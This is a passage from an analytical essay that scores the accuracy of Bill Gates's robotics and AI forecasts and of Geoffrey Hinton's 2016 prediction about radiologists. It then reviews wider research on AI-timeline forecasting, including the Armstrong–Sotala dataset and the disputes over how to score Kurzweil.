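The ministry's target failed under any reasonable definition. The federation counted 8.7 million personal robots sold worldwide by the end of 2009 and expected another 11.4 million from 2010 to 2013, for a total of about 20 million, toys included. South Korea had roughly 18 million households, so it would have needed about nine in ten of those robots to meet the target. But Gates accurately reported the target as a hope, so a scorer shouldn't treat it as an 80% forecast.

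#### A $50 billion industry by 2025

Growing from $5 billion to $50 billion in 18 or 19 years takes only about 13% a year. But the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019) puts sales of personal and household robots, including toys, at $3.66 billion in 2018. Sales would then have had to grow by about 45% a year to reach $50 billion in 2025. The federation's *Market for Professional and Domestic Service Robots Booms in 2018* forecast 2022 sales of about $9.7 billion for household robots and just under $1.7 billion for toys. Even from that level, sales would have had to grow by more than 60% a year for three years to reach the target. By this definition, the $50 billion forecast almost certainly missed.

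The Japanese association probably used a wider definition than the joint survey, which valued its seven million robots at about $7.4 billion over four years. That is less than $2 billion a year, compared with the association's $5 billion. Computer & Automation reports that the federation put 2011 sales for private use at only $454 million. If a scorer now widened the definition to include camera drones or partly self-driving cars, the industry might well pass $50 billion. Gates anticipated this problem when he wrote in 2007 that "we probably will not even call them robots".

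The verdict is even less clear because the industry seems to have grown faster than the forecast implied, but from a much lower starting point. By the federation's figures, sales rose about eightfold from 2011 to 2018, or roughly 35% a year, though some of that increase may come from better reporting.

The robots people bought also differed from those Gates had in mind. Of the 12.2 million household robots sold in 2018, more than 11.6 million cleaned floors. He had also thought robots would probably help and accompany elderly people, but robots for elderly and disabled people made up only 1.3% of the value of personal robot sales that year, or about $48 million.

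### Five claims due in January 2025

On 28 January 2015, Gates answered questions on Reddit and made five predictions for the next ten years. Design News (2015) quotes his forecast in full. He wrote that "problems like vision and speech understanding and translation will be very good", and that robot tasks "like picking fruit or moving a hospital patient will be solved".

The three software claims came true. In a later Reddit session, Gates described vision and speech as "largely solved", according to *Bill Gates Reveals The Technological Advance He's Looking Forward To* (Reid, 2018). He was judging his own forecast, so test results are better evidence. Microsoft researchers reported that their systems matched people on standard tests of image labelling in 2015, of transcribing telephone conversations in 2016 and of translating Chinese news into English in 2018. Other researchers disputed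 the translation result, but "very good" is a lower standard than matching a professional. By January 2025, anyone with a phone could get a usable translation of a menu or a conversation in any major language, though the quality was still poor for many smaller ones.

The two robot claims failed. In January 2025 people still picked most fresh fruit by hand. Several companies were testing robots in orchards and strawberry fields, but Abundant Robotics, one of the best-known makers of apple-picking robots, had closed in 2021. The fruit-picking claim would be true if it required only that a machine can pick some kind of fruit, but machines were already harvesting wine grapes decades before Gates made his forecast.

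Hospital staff still moved patients too, often with hoists they operated themselves. In February 2015 the Japanese research institute Riken showed a bear-shaped robot that could lift a person out of bed, but it remained a research prototype. Gates had been more cautious in 2008, when he told Scientific American that getting robots to move people around was "very hard".

Gates gave no probabilities. "Will be" suggests high confidence, perhaps 80%, but the score also depends on how the scorer divides the forecast. If it is split into two claims, one about software and one about robots, one succeeded and one failed, and the Brier score is (0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 2, or 0.34. If it is split into five, three succeeded and two failed, and the score is (3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 5, or 0.28. Both are worse than the 0.25 he would have received by saying 50% each time.

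Scoring Gates's forecast as five separate claims is fairer than bundling some of them, because each could have come out differently. Giving a bundle 80% also attributes more confidence to Gates than giving each part 80%. If the three software claims were independent and each had an 80% chance, the chance of all three coming true would be about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They were far from independent, because the same advance in neural networks improved all three kinds of software, so the five claims contain less information than five unrelated forecasts would.

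The table shows how the score for the five claims changes with the confidence a scorer reads into "will be".

| Confidence in each claim | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Gates's forecasts beat the 50% baseline on the Brier score only if he was between 50% and 70% confident in them, a range few people would infer from his wording.

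That month he also told Levy that machines would not replace workers dramatically within ten years, a forecast that is easy to overlook because it predicted little change. That came true. As late as January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the consultancy Oxford Economics, firms did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. The consultancy suspected that some were blaming AI for ordinary job cuts.

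### The forecasts of 2023

Gates made several short-range forecasts in 2023. In his March essay, he wrote that chatbots recommended hotels that didn't exist, because they couldn't distinguish requests for fiction from requests for facts, and that they got maths problems wrong. He expected developers to have such problems "largely fixed in less than two years", or before late March 2025.

Models' maths improved enough to count as a success. By early 2025, models trained to reason at length could solve most of the problems in difficult school competitions, though they were still poor at writing full proofs. Models invented answers less often, but the problem was far from fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI published a paper on why language models still made things up.

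That April, Gates spoke at an education conference in San Diego. According to Futurism, he said that in the next 18 months AI would "come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing", with help in maths to follow. GeekWire reports that he expected AI to match a human tutor "eventually", but he gave no deadline for that. Later accounts often merge the two claims into a forecast that AI would be as good as a human tutor within 18 months. Gates also warned investors that education technology would have far more financial failures than successes in the short run, as internet companies had from 1999 to 2001.

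Gates's claim about a teacher's aide was due in October 2024 and came true, but he deserves little credit for it because a month before the talk he had written that teachers were "already using tools like ChatGPT" to comment on pupils' writing. The claim would probably have failed under a stricter rule, such as requiring that most teachers use AI this way.

In December 2023, Gates forecast that people in high-income countries were 18 to 24 months away from using AI widely, according to The Chronicle, a newspaper in Washington state. By the later date, December 2025, this had come true by most standards. That October, OpenAI announced that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, though that figure is not limited to high-income countries. The forecast would fail if "widely" meant that most adults used AI every day.

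### Gates's score so far

The table lists Gates's own forecasts whose dates have passed. The last column gives the verdict under a different criterion that a reasonable person might choose.

| Made | Claim | Due | Came true? | Under another criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Computers understand any spoken sentence | 2005 | No | Yes, if transcribing is enough |
| Oct 1997 | Speech is a standard way to use a computer | Oct 2007 | No | Yes, if Windows only has to include it |
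| Feb 2008 | More searches by speech than by keyboard | Feb 2013 | No | No |
| Jan 2015 | Vision very good | Jan 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Jan 2015 | Speech understanding very good | Jan 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Jan 2015 | Translation very good | Jan 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Jan 2015 | Robots can pick fruit | Jan 2025 | No | Yes, if any fruit and any machine count |
| Jan 2015 | Robots can move hospital patients | Jan 2025 | No | No |
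| Jan 2015 | No dramatic replacement of workers | Jan 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Mar 2023 | Maths mistakes largely fixed | Mar 2025 | Yes | No, if full proofs count |
| Mar 2023 | Invented answers largely fixed | Mar 2025 | No | No |
| Apr 2023 | AI gives feedback on pupils' writing | Oct 2024 | Yes | No, if most teachers must use it |
| Dec 2023 | Wide use in rich countries | Dec 2025 | Yes | No, if most adults must use it daily |

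Seven of the 13 forecasts came true. Assigning each one 80% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.32 and a logarithmic score of 0.86, both worse than assigning each one 50%. The Brier score would be 0.27 at 70% confidence and 0.38 at 90%.

The choice of criterion affects the score even more. If all the looser rules applied, ten of the 13 forecasts would have come true and the Brier score would be 0.18, compared with four forecasts and a score of 0.46 under the stricter rules. Anyone who reports a single number for Gates's accuracy has made these choices for the reader, perhaps without noticing.

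Another baseline is a forecaster who always predicts that things will stay as they are. This forecaster would have been wrong about the six changes that happened, right about the six that didn't, and right, like Gates, that machines would not replace workers dramatically. That is also seven out of 13, so at the same confidence the two would tie. This is disappointing for someone with Gates's knowledge and contacts, though 13 claims are too few to show that he is no better than the baseline in general.

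#### Late, but in the right direction

None of the six misses was clearly wrong about direction. Computers learned to handle ordinary conversation, but only with ChatGPT in 2022, about 17 years after the 1995 forecast was due. Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, four years after the deadline for speech as a standard interface. Invented answers became less common, and people started to search by voice.

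Getting the direction right is a weak defence, because almost anyone who predicts that a technology will improve is eventually right about that, and a reader planning for the next ten years needs the date. But it does distinguish Gates from someone who was wrong about where the technology was going.

#### Software and physical work

In the 2015 group, all three claims about software came true and both claims about physical work failed. The robot figures Gates quoted in 2007 fit the same pattern. A plausible reason is that physical work needs much higher reliability before anyone will use the machine. A bad translation usually confuses its reader for a moment, but a robot that drops a patient can kill someone. In 2019 Gates made a similar point to GeekWire about driving, which he thought demanded so much reliability in unexpected situations that "there's just no magic way to do it".

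The pattern is less general than it looks. Gates's 1995, 1997 and 2008 forecasts about speech were about software, and they all failed, so the success of his 2015 forecasts owes a lot to when he made them, shortly after neural networks had begun to transform the field. Only two of his own claims about physical work have reached their deadlines, and both had the same deadline.

In the 1990s, AI software moved more slowly than Gates expected. His shortened timeline for superintelligence and his surprise at the biology exam suggest that it has moved faster than he expected in the 2020s, though neither can be scored.

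### Forecasts still to come due

| Made | Claim | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Much lower demand for workers with many kinds of skill | 2034 |
| Jan 2015 | Replacement of workers could be dramatic | 2035 to 2045 |
| June 2016 | More robots driving cars and cleaning rooms | 2026 or 2035 |
| Feb 2017 | Robots do warehouse work and driving | 2037 |
| Mar 2023 | AI software revolutionises teaching and learning | 2028 to 2033 |
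| Mar 2023 | The key step to AGI | 2033 to 2123 |
| Nov 2023 | AI agents replace separate apps | Nov 2028 |
| Dec 2023 | Wide use of AI outside rich countries | Dec 2026 |
| 2025 | Great medical advice and tutoring are free and commonplace | 2035 |
| Jan 2026 | AI has a growing effect on jobs | Jan 2031 |

Business Insider's *Bill Gates* quotes the 2014 forecast, and the World Economic Forum (2017) reports the one about warehouses and driving. The due date of the 2016 forecast is uncertain. Fudzilla's *Super Gates takes on AI* (2016) reports that Gates said "19 years", an oddly exact number that may be a typo for "10", since 9 and 0 are adjacent on a keyboard. Scorers should check a recording before scoring that forecast.

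A scorer can still set criteria for the other forecasts before their outcomes are known. The forecast about agents is the most specific. In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, Gates wrote that within five years "you won't have to use different apps for different tasks", and that anyone online would be able to have a capable AI assistant. The claim about assistants is much easier to satisfy. A scorer could judge it by whether such an assistant is on sale worldwide at a price most internet users can afford. The claim about apps needs evidence of what people do, such as a survey showing that most of them hand everyday tasks to an agent.

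Even if both forecasts come true, they won't show that Gates had more foresight than his peers. Taylor (2023) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had predicted two months earlier that everybody would have an AI assistant within five years. Comparing Gates's forecasts with what other informed people expected at the time is a stricter test than comparing them with chance.

A headline has already distorted Gates's 2025 forecast. On *The Tonight Show*, Gates said that over the next decade "great medical advice, great tutoring" would become free and commonplace, according to a transcript from Grabien. Asked whether people would still be needed, he replied, "Not for most things." The headline of Tech.co's *Bill Gates* combined the two statements into a prediction that people won't be needed for most things in ten years. A scorer in 2035 should judge the claim about advice and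 tutoring, because that is the one Gates gave a ten-year timeframe.

That claim also seems to conflict with his March 2023 essay, which listed "teaching, caring for patients, and supporting the elderly" as things software would never do. Both statements could turn out to be right, because giving advice is only part of a doctor's work and tutoring only part of a teacher's. But a forecast that something will never happen has no due date, so events can disprove it but never conclusively confirm it.

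## Judging Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

Hinton's best-known wrong prediction is a single remark, made with far more confidence than the many modest claims Gates got wrong. In late 2016, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images.

### What Hinton said in Toronto

Hinton was speaking at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. *Is the singularity near*, a page on a website about MRI scanning, quotes him at length. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. Then he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would "do better than radiologists",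 because it would get much more experience. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

Many retellings drop that last sentence, which moves the deadline from late 2021 to late 2026. Both dates have now passed.

The economist Joshua Gans was in the room and remembers "extraordinary confidence". Bengio and another leading researcher, Richard Sutton, were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected. Gans separates the forecast, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew a great deal about the technology behind the forecast, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work, which he knew much less about. Listeners also inferred that radiologists would soon be out of work. Hinton did not say this explicitly, but his comparison of them to a coyote in mid-air strongly suggested it.

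### How well AI reads one kind of scan

The best trial evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to the normal procedure or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

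Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

AusDoc's headline is less well supported. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, after a woman has had an all-clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which gives the 12% drop. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the drop could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did.

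The MASAI trial can't settle Hinton's forecast, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. It tested whether software could replace the second reader in most cases. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read a screening mammogram, so they have no second reader to replace.

A result published in *Science* on 18 September 2026, only weeks before the ten-year limit ran out, is much closer to what Hinton described. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou built *RADAR*, a model that looks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the abdomen. They trained it on more than 400,000 CT scans (detailed X-ray images taken in slices) and the doctors' reports on them. The Paper's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the model and 26 radiologists each read the scans of 300 patients. On average, the model did better than all 15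 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones. The other three senior radiologists beat it by a small margin.

On nearly 40,000 routine examinations, the model's average AUC was 0.913, which means that, given one patient with a condition and one without, it would rate the first as likelier to have it about 91% of the time. Hinton's reasoning holds up well here, since the researchers got this performance by giving a network more examples of one kind of scan than most doctors will ever see. But the model uses only that kind of scan, while doctors also use the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests. DAMO Academy itself compares the model to navigation software that helps the doctor, who makes the final diagnosis.

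### How well AI reads everything else

In one day, a radiologist might read a chest X-ray, a brain MRI and an X-ray of a child's broken wrist. The writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes at length, explained in 2025 that most radiology software detects a single condition in a single type of image. One model detects lung nodules and another detects rib fractures, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of the day's work. RADAR removes much of that problem for the abdomen, but not for the rest of the body.

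General models such as Claude and Gemini accept any image, so they are a better test of whether AI can read varied scans. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a set of 200 cases from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. Each answer includes a confidence rating. A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but several models gave many wrong diagnoses with full confidence.

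The gap between radiologists and AI models is closing quickly. On the first version of the test, in September 2025, radiologists got 83% right and the best model got about 30%. Developers have released stronger models since the second version.

*ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate the software radiologists use, shows that models of early 2026 could work the viewer but mostly could not find and mark the abnormality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every annotation task when the testers supplied the correct findings, but only 2% when they did not. The best model completed 25% without the findings.

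Radiologists must also write a report on everything relevant in the scan, including things nobody asked about. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* lists drafting a report from scratch among the more complicated tasks for Merlin, an AI model for CT scans, and predicting diagnosis codes among the more direct ones. Developers are still working on automated report writing. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a model meant to generate reports from many kinds of CT scan. On 30 November 2026, Aidoc still described First Read, its software for drafting comprehensive reports, as investigational, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

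The verdict on capability therefore depends on what "do better than radiologists" covers.

| Criterion | By late 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One model beats most radiologists on scans of one body region | No | Yes, for abdominal CT in a controlled test |
| AI beats radiologists on varied, difficult cases | No | No, though nearly level on accuracy alone |
| AI could replace radiologists entirely if the rules allowed it | No | No |

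The last criterion comes from a comment in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* The commenter set it, with a deadline of November 2026, before the outcome was known. It is fair in that respect, but it is stricter than Hinton's forecast. The criterion in the middle row is closer to what he said. By that criterion, he was clearly wrong about five years and also wrong about ten, though by a margin that was shrinking fast as the deadline arrived.

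### What happened to radiologists' jobs

The forecast of job loss failed much more clearly. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects recent American figures. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (GRASP Lab, 2026), a repost of a CNN article, adds the government's employment projection, and *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Stempniak) adds a projection from the American College of Radiology.

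| Measure (United States) | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Open job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 were over 60 days old | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Projected employment, 2024 to 2034 | Up 5%, compared with 3% for all jobs | GRASP Lab |
| Projected supply over 30 years | Up 26% | Stempniak |

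The projections are the weakest evidence in the table because they are forecasts too, and a sudden improvement in AI could make them wrong. Some popular figures also need careful reading. Stempniak reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, but this is one famous hospital, and its growth rate is more than five times the national rate. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) sets his remark beside a shortage of 600 "imaging techs" in the San Francisco Bay Area in its headline. Imaging techs operate the scanners, but Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the results.

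### Why better reading did not cut jobs

Interpreting images takes only about a third of radiologists' time, according to Mousa. They also supervise examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and in some specialities treat patients by guiding instruments through the body. The Paper reports that RADAR cut the time to read a scan by 30.7%. If a third of the job took 30.7% less time, the whole job would take about 10% less.

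Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. This was partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster, but Americans also got older and more of them had health insurance, so the rise doesn't prove that automation creates its own demand.

If AI took over all the reading, which is a third of the work on each scan, and the rest of the work stayed the same, a rough calculation suggests that the number of scans would have to rise by 50% to keep the same number of radiologists busy. At the recent rate of growth, that would take about 13 years. Gradual automation could therefore have little visible effect on employment, but a sudden jump could put many radiologists out of work before demand caught up.

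Rules also keep doctors involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Nobody has settled who is liable when software misses a tumour. Mousa adds that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients, and that a company must seek new approval whenever it retrains a model.

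Some of these barriers could fall much faster than others. The government could change the payment rule without any advance in technology, and a developer confident in its product could offer to accept liability. Approval is already common. Of the 1,357 AI medical devices cleared in the United States, 1,041 are for radiology. Procedures and difficult conversations with patients will probably take longer to automate.

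Gans compares radiologists to canaries in a coal mine. Their job looked more exposed to AI than almost any other, so he takes their success as an encouraging sign for everyone else. That inference is too strong, because radiologists have so far thrived alongside software that mostly answers narrow questions. Hospitals have not yet tried working with AI that can read nearly any scan on its own. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, draws a similar lesson in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, but only if AI does not leap to something like AGI.

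### Hinton's defence

In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most images.

His explanation fits his forecast but not his advice to stop training radiologists. Someone who expected AI to take over only the image analysis, and knew that this was a third of the work, would have had no reason to give that advice.

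He gave a more convincing account in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the profession on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. So Hinton probably did mean image analysis in 2016, but he also thought it was more or less the whole job. He also admitted that he was wrong to assume faster reading would mean fewer radiologists, because doctors order more scans when scans are cheaper.

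Hinton remembers the occasion less accurately. He told the interviewer that he had not thought of the remark as a public statement and that it was "just a lecture at a hospital". He may well have said it at a hospital too, since he mentioned doing so in the 2016 remark, but the version people usually quote comes from a video of him speaking on stage at a conference.

"Wrong on timing, not direction" is a fair judgment of Hinton's forecast about what AI would be able to do. He also got the direction of employment wrong, because the number of radiologists rose. His advice to stop training radiologists depended on when machines would take over. A student who starts medical school needs about ten years to become a radiologist and might then work for 30, so a takeover in 2021 would affect that career very differently from one in 2035 or 2050.

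Hinton has also moved the deadline. In 2023 he said that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or by 2033 to 2038, according to a radiology resident writing in The New Republic in October 2024. In June 2026 Hinton said that AI would "in the end" read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. That goes further than the partnership he described in 2025, but it has no date, so nobody can score it.

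### The price of "completely obvious"

Hinton gave no probability, but few people would call something "completely obvious" if they thought it less than 95% likely. Suppose he was 95% sure that AI would read varied scans better than radiologists within ten years. Under the scoring rules used for Gates, that miss would get a Brier score of 0.95², or about 0.90, and a logarithmic score of −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.49 and 1.20, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and 0.69.

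After such a miss, a forecaster would need three correct forecasts at 95% to beat the average Brier score of someone who always says 50%, and four to beat their average logarithmic score.

One miss does not prove overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong about one in 20 of the predictions they call 95% likely. The stronger criticism is that Hinton had reason to be less sure, because he was forecasting the future of a profession he had not studied. For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors examined what radiologists do. They found Hinton's technical forecast compelling, but concluded that people would still have to choose which images to take, interpret the software's output and sometimes overrule it.

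### Whether the advice did harm

Hospitals ignored Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. If they had stopped admitting residents in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have started to fall in 2022, because residents spend a year in general medicine and then four in radiology. Assuming 1,000 places a year, the country would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists, on top of the existing shortage.

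It is harder to tell whether the remark put students off. The number of training places depends on hospitals and doesn't show how many people wanted to enter the field. A proper test would compare the number of applicants each year since 2015 with the numbers for other specialities. The evidence from inside the profession is anecdotal. The resident in The New Republic knew "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries about the same thing, but also described radiology as one of the most competitive programmes in medicine, which doesn't suggest a collapse in interest.

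The advice would have been poor even if the forecast had been likely to come true. Training too many radiologists wastes some money and means some doctors have to change speciality, whereas training none leaves patients waiting for scans and creates a shortage that takes years to fix. Someone who thought the forecast 50% or even 80% likely could still have sensibly kept the training programmes open.

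There is another reason to keep training radiologists, even if AI improves greatly. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. Inexperienced radiologists are more likely than experienced ones to accept an incorrect reading from AI, according to The New Republic. O'Donnell and Jones warn that AI may also take over the routine work that beginners learn from, though they give no figures for how often this has happened.

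### What the miss implies for his other forecasts

Huang has used the radiology remark against Hinton's warnings about AI in general. The remark is relevant evidence, but it does not show that Hinton always predicts advances too early. In 2015, a year before the remark, he told Bostrom that AI in the full sense would come "no sooner than 2070", an estimate he now considers far too late.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed mainly because he misjudged how employers and patients would respond to what a network can do. The miss is therefore a better reason to doubt his forecasts about jobs than his dates for superintelligence. Those dates are forecasts of capability, the subject he knows best, and since 2023 he has usually given them as wide, hedged ranges instead of calling anything obvious.

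Hinton was still making such predictions in June 2026, when he told Big Technology that AI will replace everyone in call centres because demand for that work does not grow much when it gets cheaper. He had corrected one of his 2016 mistakes, which was to ignore demand. But the interviewer replied that, according to companies working on AI for customer service, the software handles the simple questions and employees now spend longer on each remaining call. If that is right, Hinton may again have treated the most routine part of a job as the whole job.

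## How technologists' accuracy compares with surveys, tournaments and large samples

Gates's 13 scored claims and Hinton's one famous miss are too few to show how well technologists forecast in general. Researchers have gathered larger samples by collecting old predictions about AI, surveying thousands of people who work on it, and running tournaments in which participants state probabilities that organisers later score.

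### Dates for human-level AI since 1950

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), they reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. The experts often disagreed by 50 years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, given in 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

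A predicted date about 20 years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant, but is unlikely to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the person's expected life.

They had expected poor forecasts because experts usually develop good judgment by finding out quickly whether they were right, and someone who predicts a date for human-level AI may have to wait decades to find out.

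The paper's best-known conclusion was that experts' predicted dates look just like everyone else's. Katja Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The data had no column for whether a person was an expert, and they had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil and several others therefore counted as experts for some predictions and as non-experts for others.

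The groups look quite different when people are sorted by what they do. Armstrong calculated the two percentages in the table for Grace's correction. The median dates come from *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, published by Grace's research group, AI Impacts, and cover only predictions made since 2000.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in over 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
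| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The samples include only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. People trying to build AGI may expect it sooner because they know more, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it. We can't tell which from the table, because most of the predicted dates haven't passed yet.

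Quoted technologists are an unrepresentative sample because people with a surprising view are more likely to announce it. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, and the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that the six public predictions from before 1980 were all unusually early, but those in a larger survey from that period were not. Hinton's "no sooner than 2070", a late date that was overheard rather than announced, also fits this pattern.

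### Five scores for Ray Kurzweil

Some predictions are old enough to mark, but reviewers disagree about how to do it. Kurzweil's record has received scores from 7% to 86%.

| Marked by | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers recruited by Armstrong | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same set | 30% |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 105, for 2019 | 24% |
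| Luu | 59, for various years | 7% |

Armstrong published the first two volunteer scores in *Assessing Kurzweil*, and the lowest score is from *Futurist predictions*, by the programmer Dan Luu. The volunteer scores are shares of all the ratings the volunteers gave, counting "weakly true" as right, while Luu gave no credit for predictions that were nearly right.

Whether predictions are scored as literally written or for getting the direction right can by itself make a large difference. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine predictions in 2004. Luu gave him 4.5 out of nine for what he had literally written, but the score would have been seven or eight with credit for being right about the direction.

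Reviewers also disagree about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. These were two separate predictions on Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil credit for half of a forecast whose only bold part had failed.

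Luu also objects to how people add up the ratings for 2019. About 12% of the individual ratings were "true", but only three of the 105 predictions (about 3%) had an average rating that rounds to "true". Luu prefers the lower figure. However, averaging pulls scores towards the middle from both ends, so it also makes fewer predictions count as false. Half of the individual ratings were "false", while only 32 predictions (30%) had an average that rounds to "false". Luu reports both counts, but quoting the 3% alone makes Kurzweil look worse than the individual ratings do.

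The percentage of predictions that came true means little unless we know how hard they were. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as the prediction that no giant economic collapse would stop growth. A forecaster who wants a high score can add any number of predictions like that.

#### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right. He and Arb Research, a small consultancy, chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, as he describes on his blog, Cold Takes. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky looked at predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Heinlein also contradicted himself, predicting in one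 place that the common cold would be conquered by 2000 and in another that people would still be looking for a cure.

Karnofsky thought these records looked "fine", and used them to argue that long-range forecasts about AI deserve attention. Luu thinks he scored them too generously. Arb grouped near misses with ambiguous cases, and Karnofsky left out the whole group. For a writer with ten hits, ten misses and ten near misses, accuracy is 50% if the near misses are left out and 33% if they count as wrong. Arb also counted as right some statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu would not have scored at all. Luu's objections are reasonable for anyone who needs to act on a predicted date. But Karnofsky was asking whether such predictions contain any information, and near misses are evidence that they do.

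#### Why Luu rates Gates highly

Luu rates Gates much higher than Kurzweil. He read memos that Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft leaders wrote between about 1990 and 1997, which became public through the legal case against the company. These leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and would matter more than any operating system. Luu attributes their foresight to detailed technical knowledge and the information they received at Microsoft. The futurists he graded mostly applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about.

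The memos give no clear deadlines, so Luu could not score them. In the same years Gates made two dated forecasts about speech recognition and missed both, so he seems to have been much better at predicting the direction of computing than its timing. Luu also admits that he chose his good forecasters from memory, which favours people whose companies did well. Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as chief executive, had similar access to information and said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

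### Surveys of AI researchers

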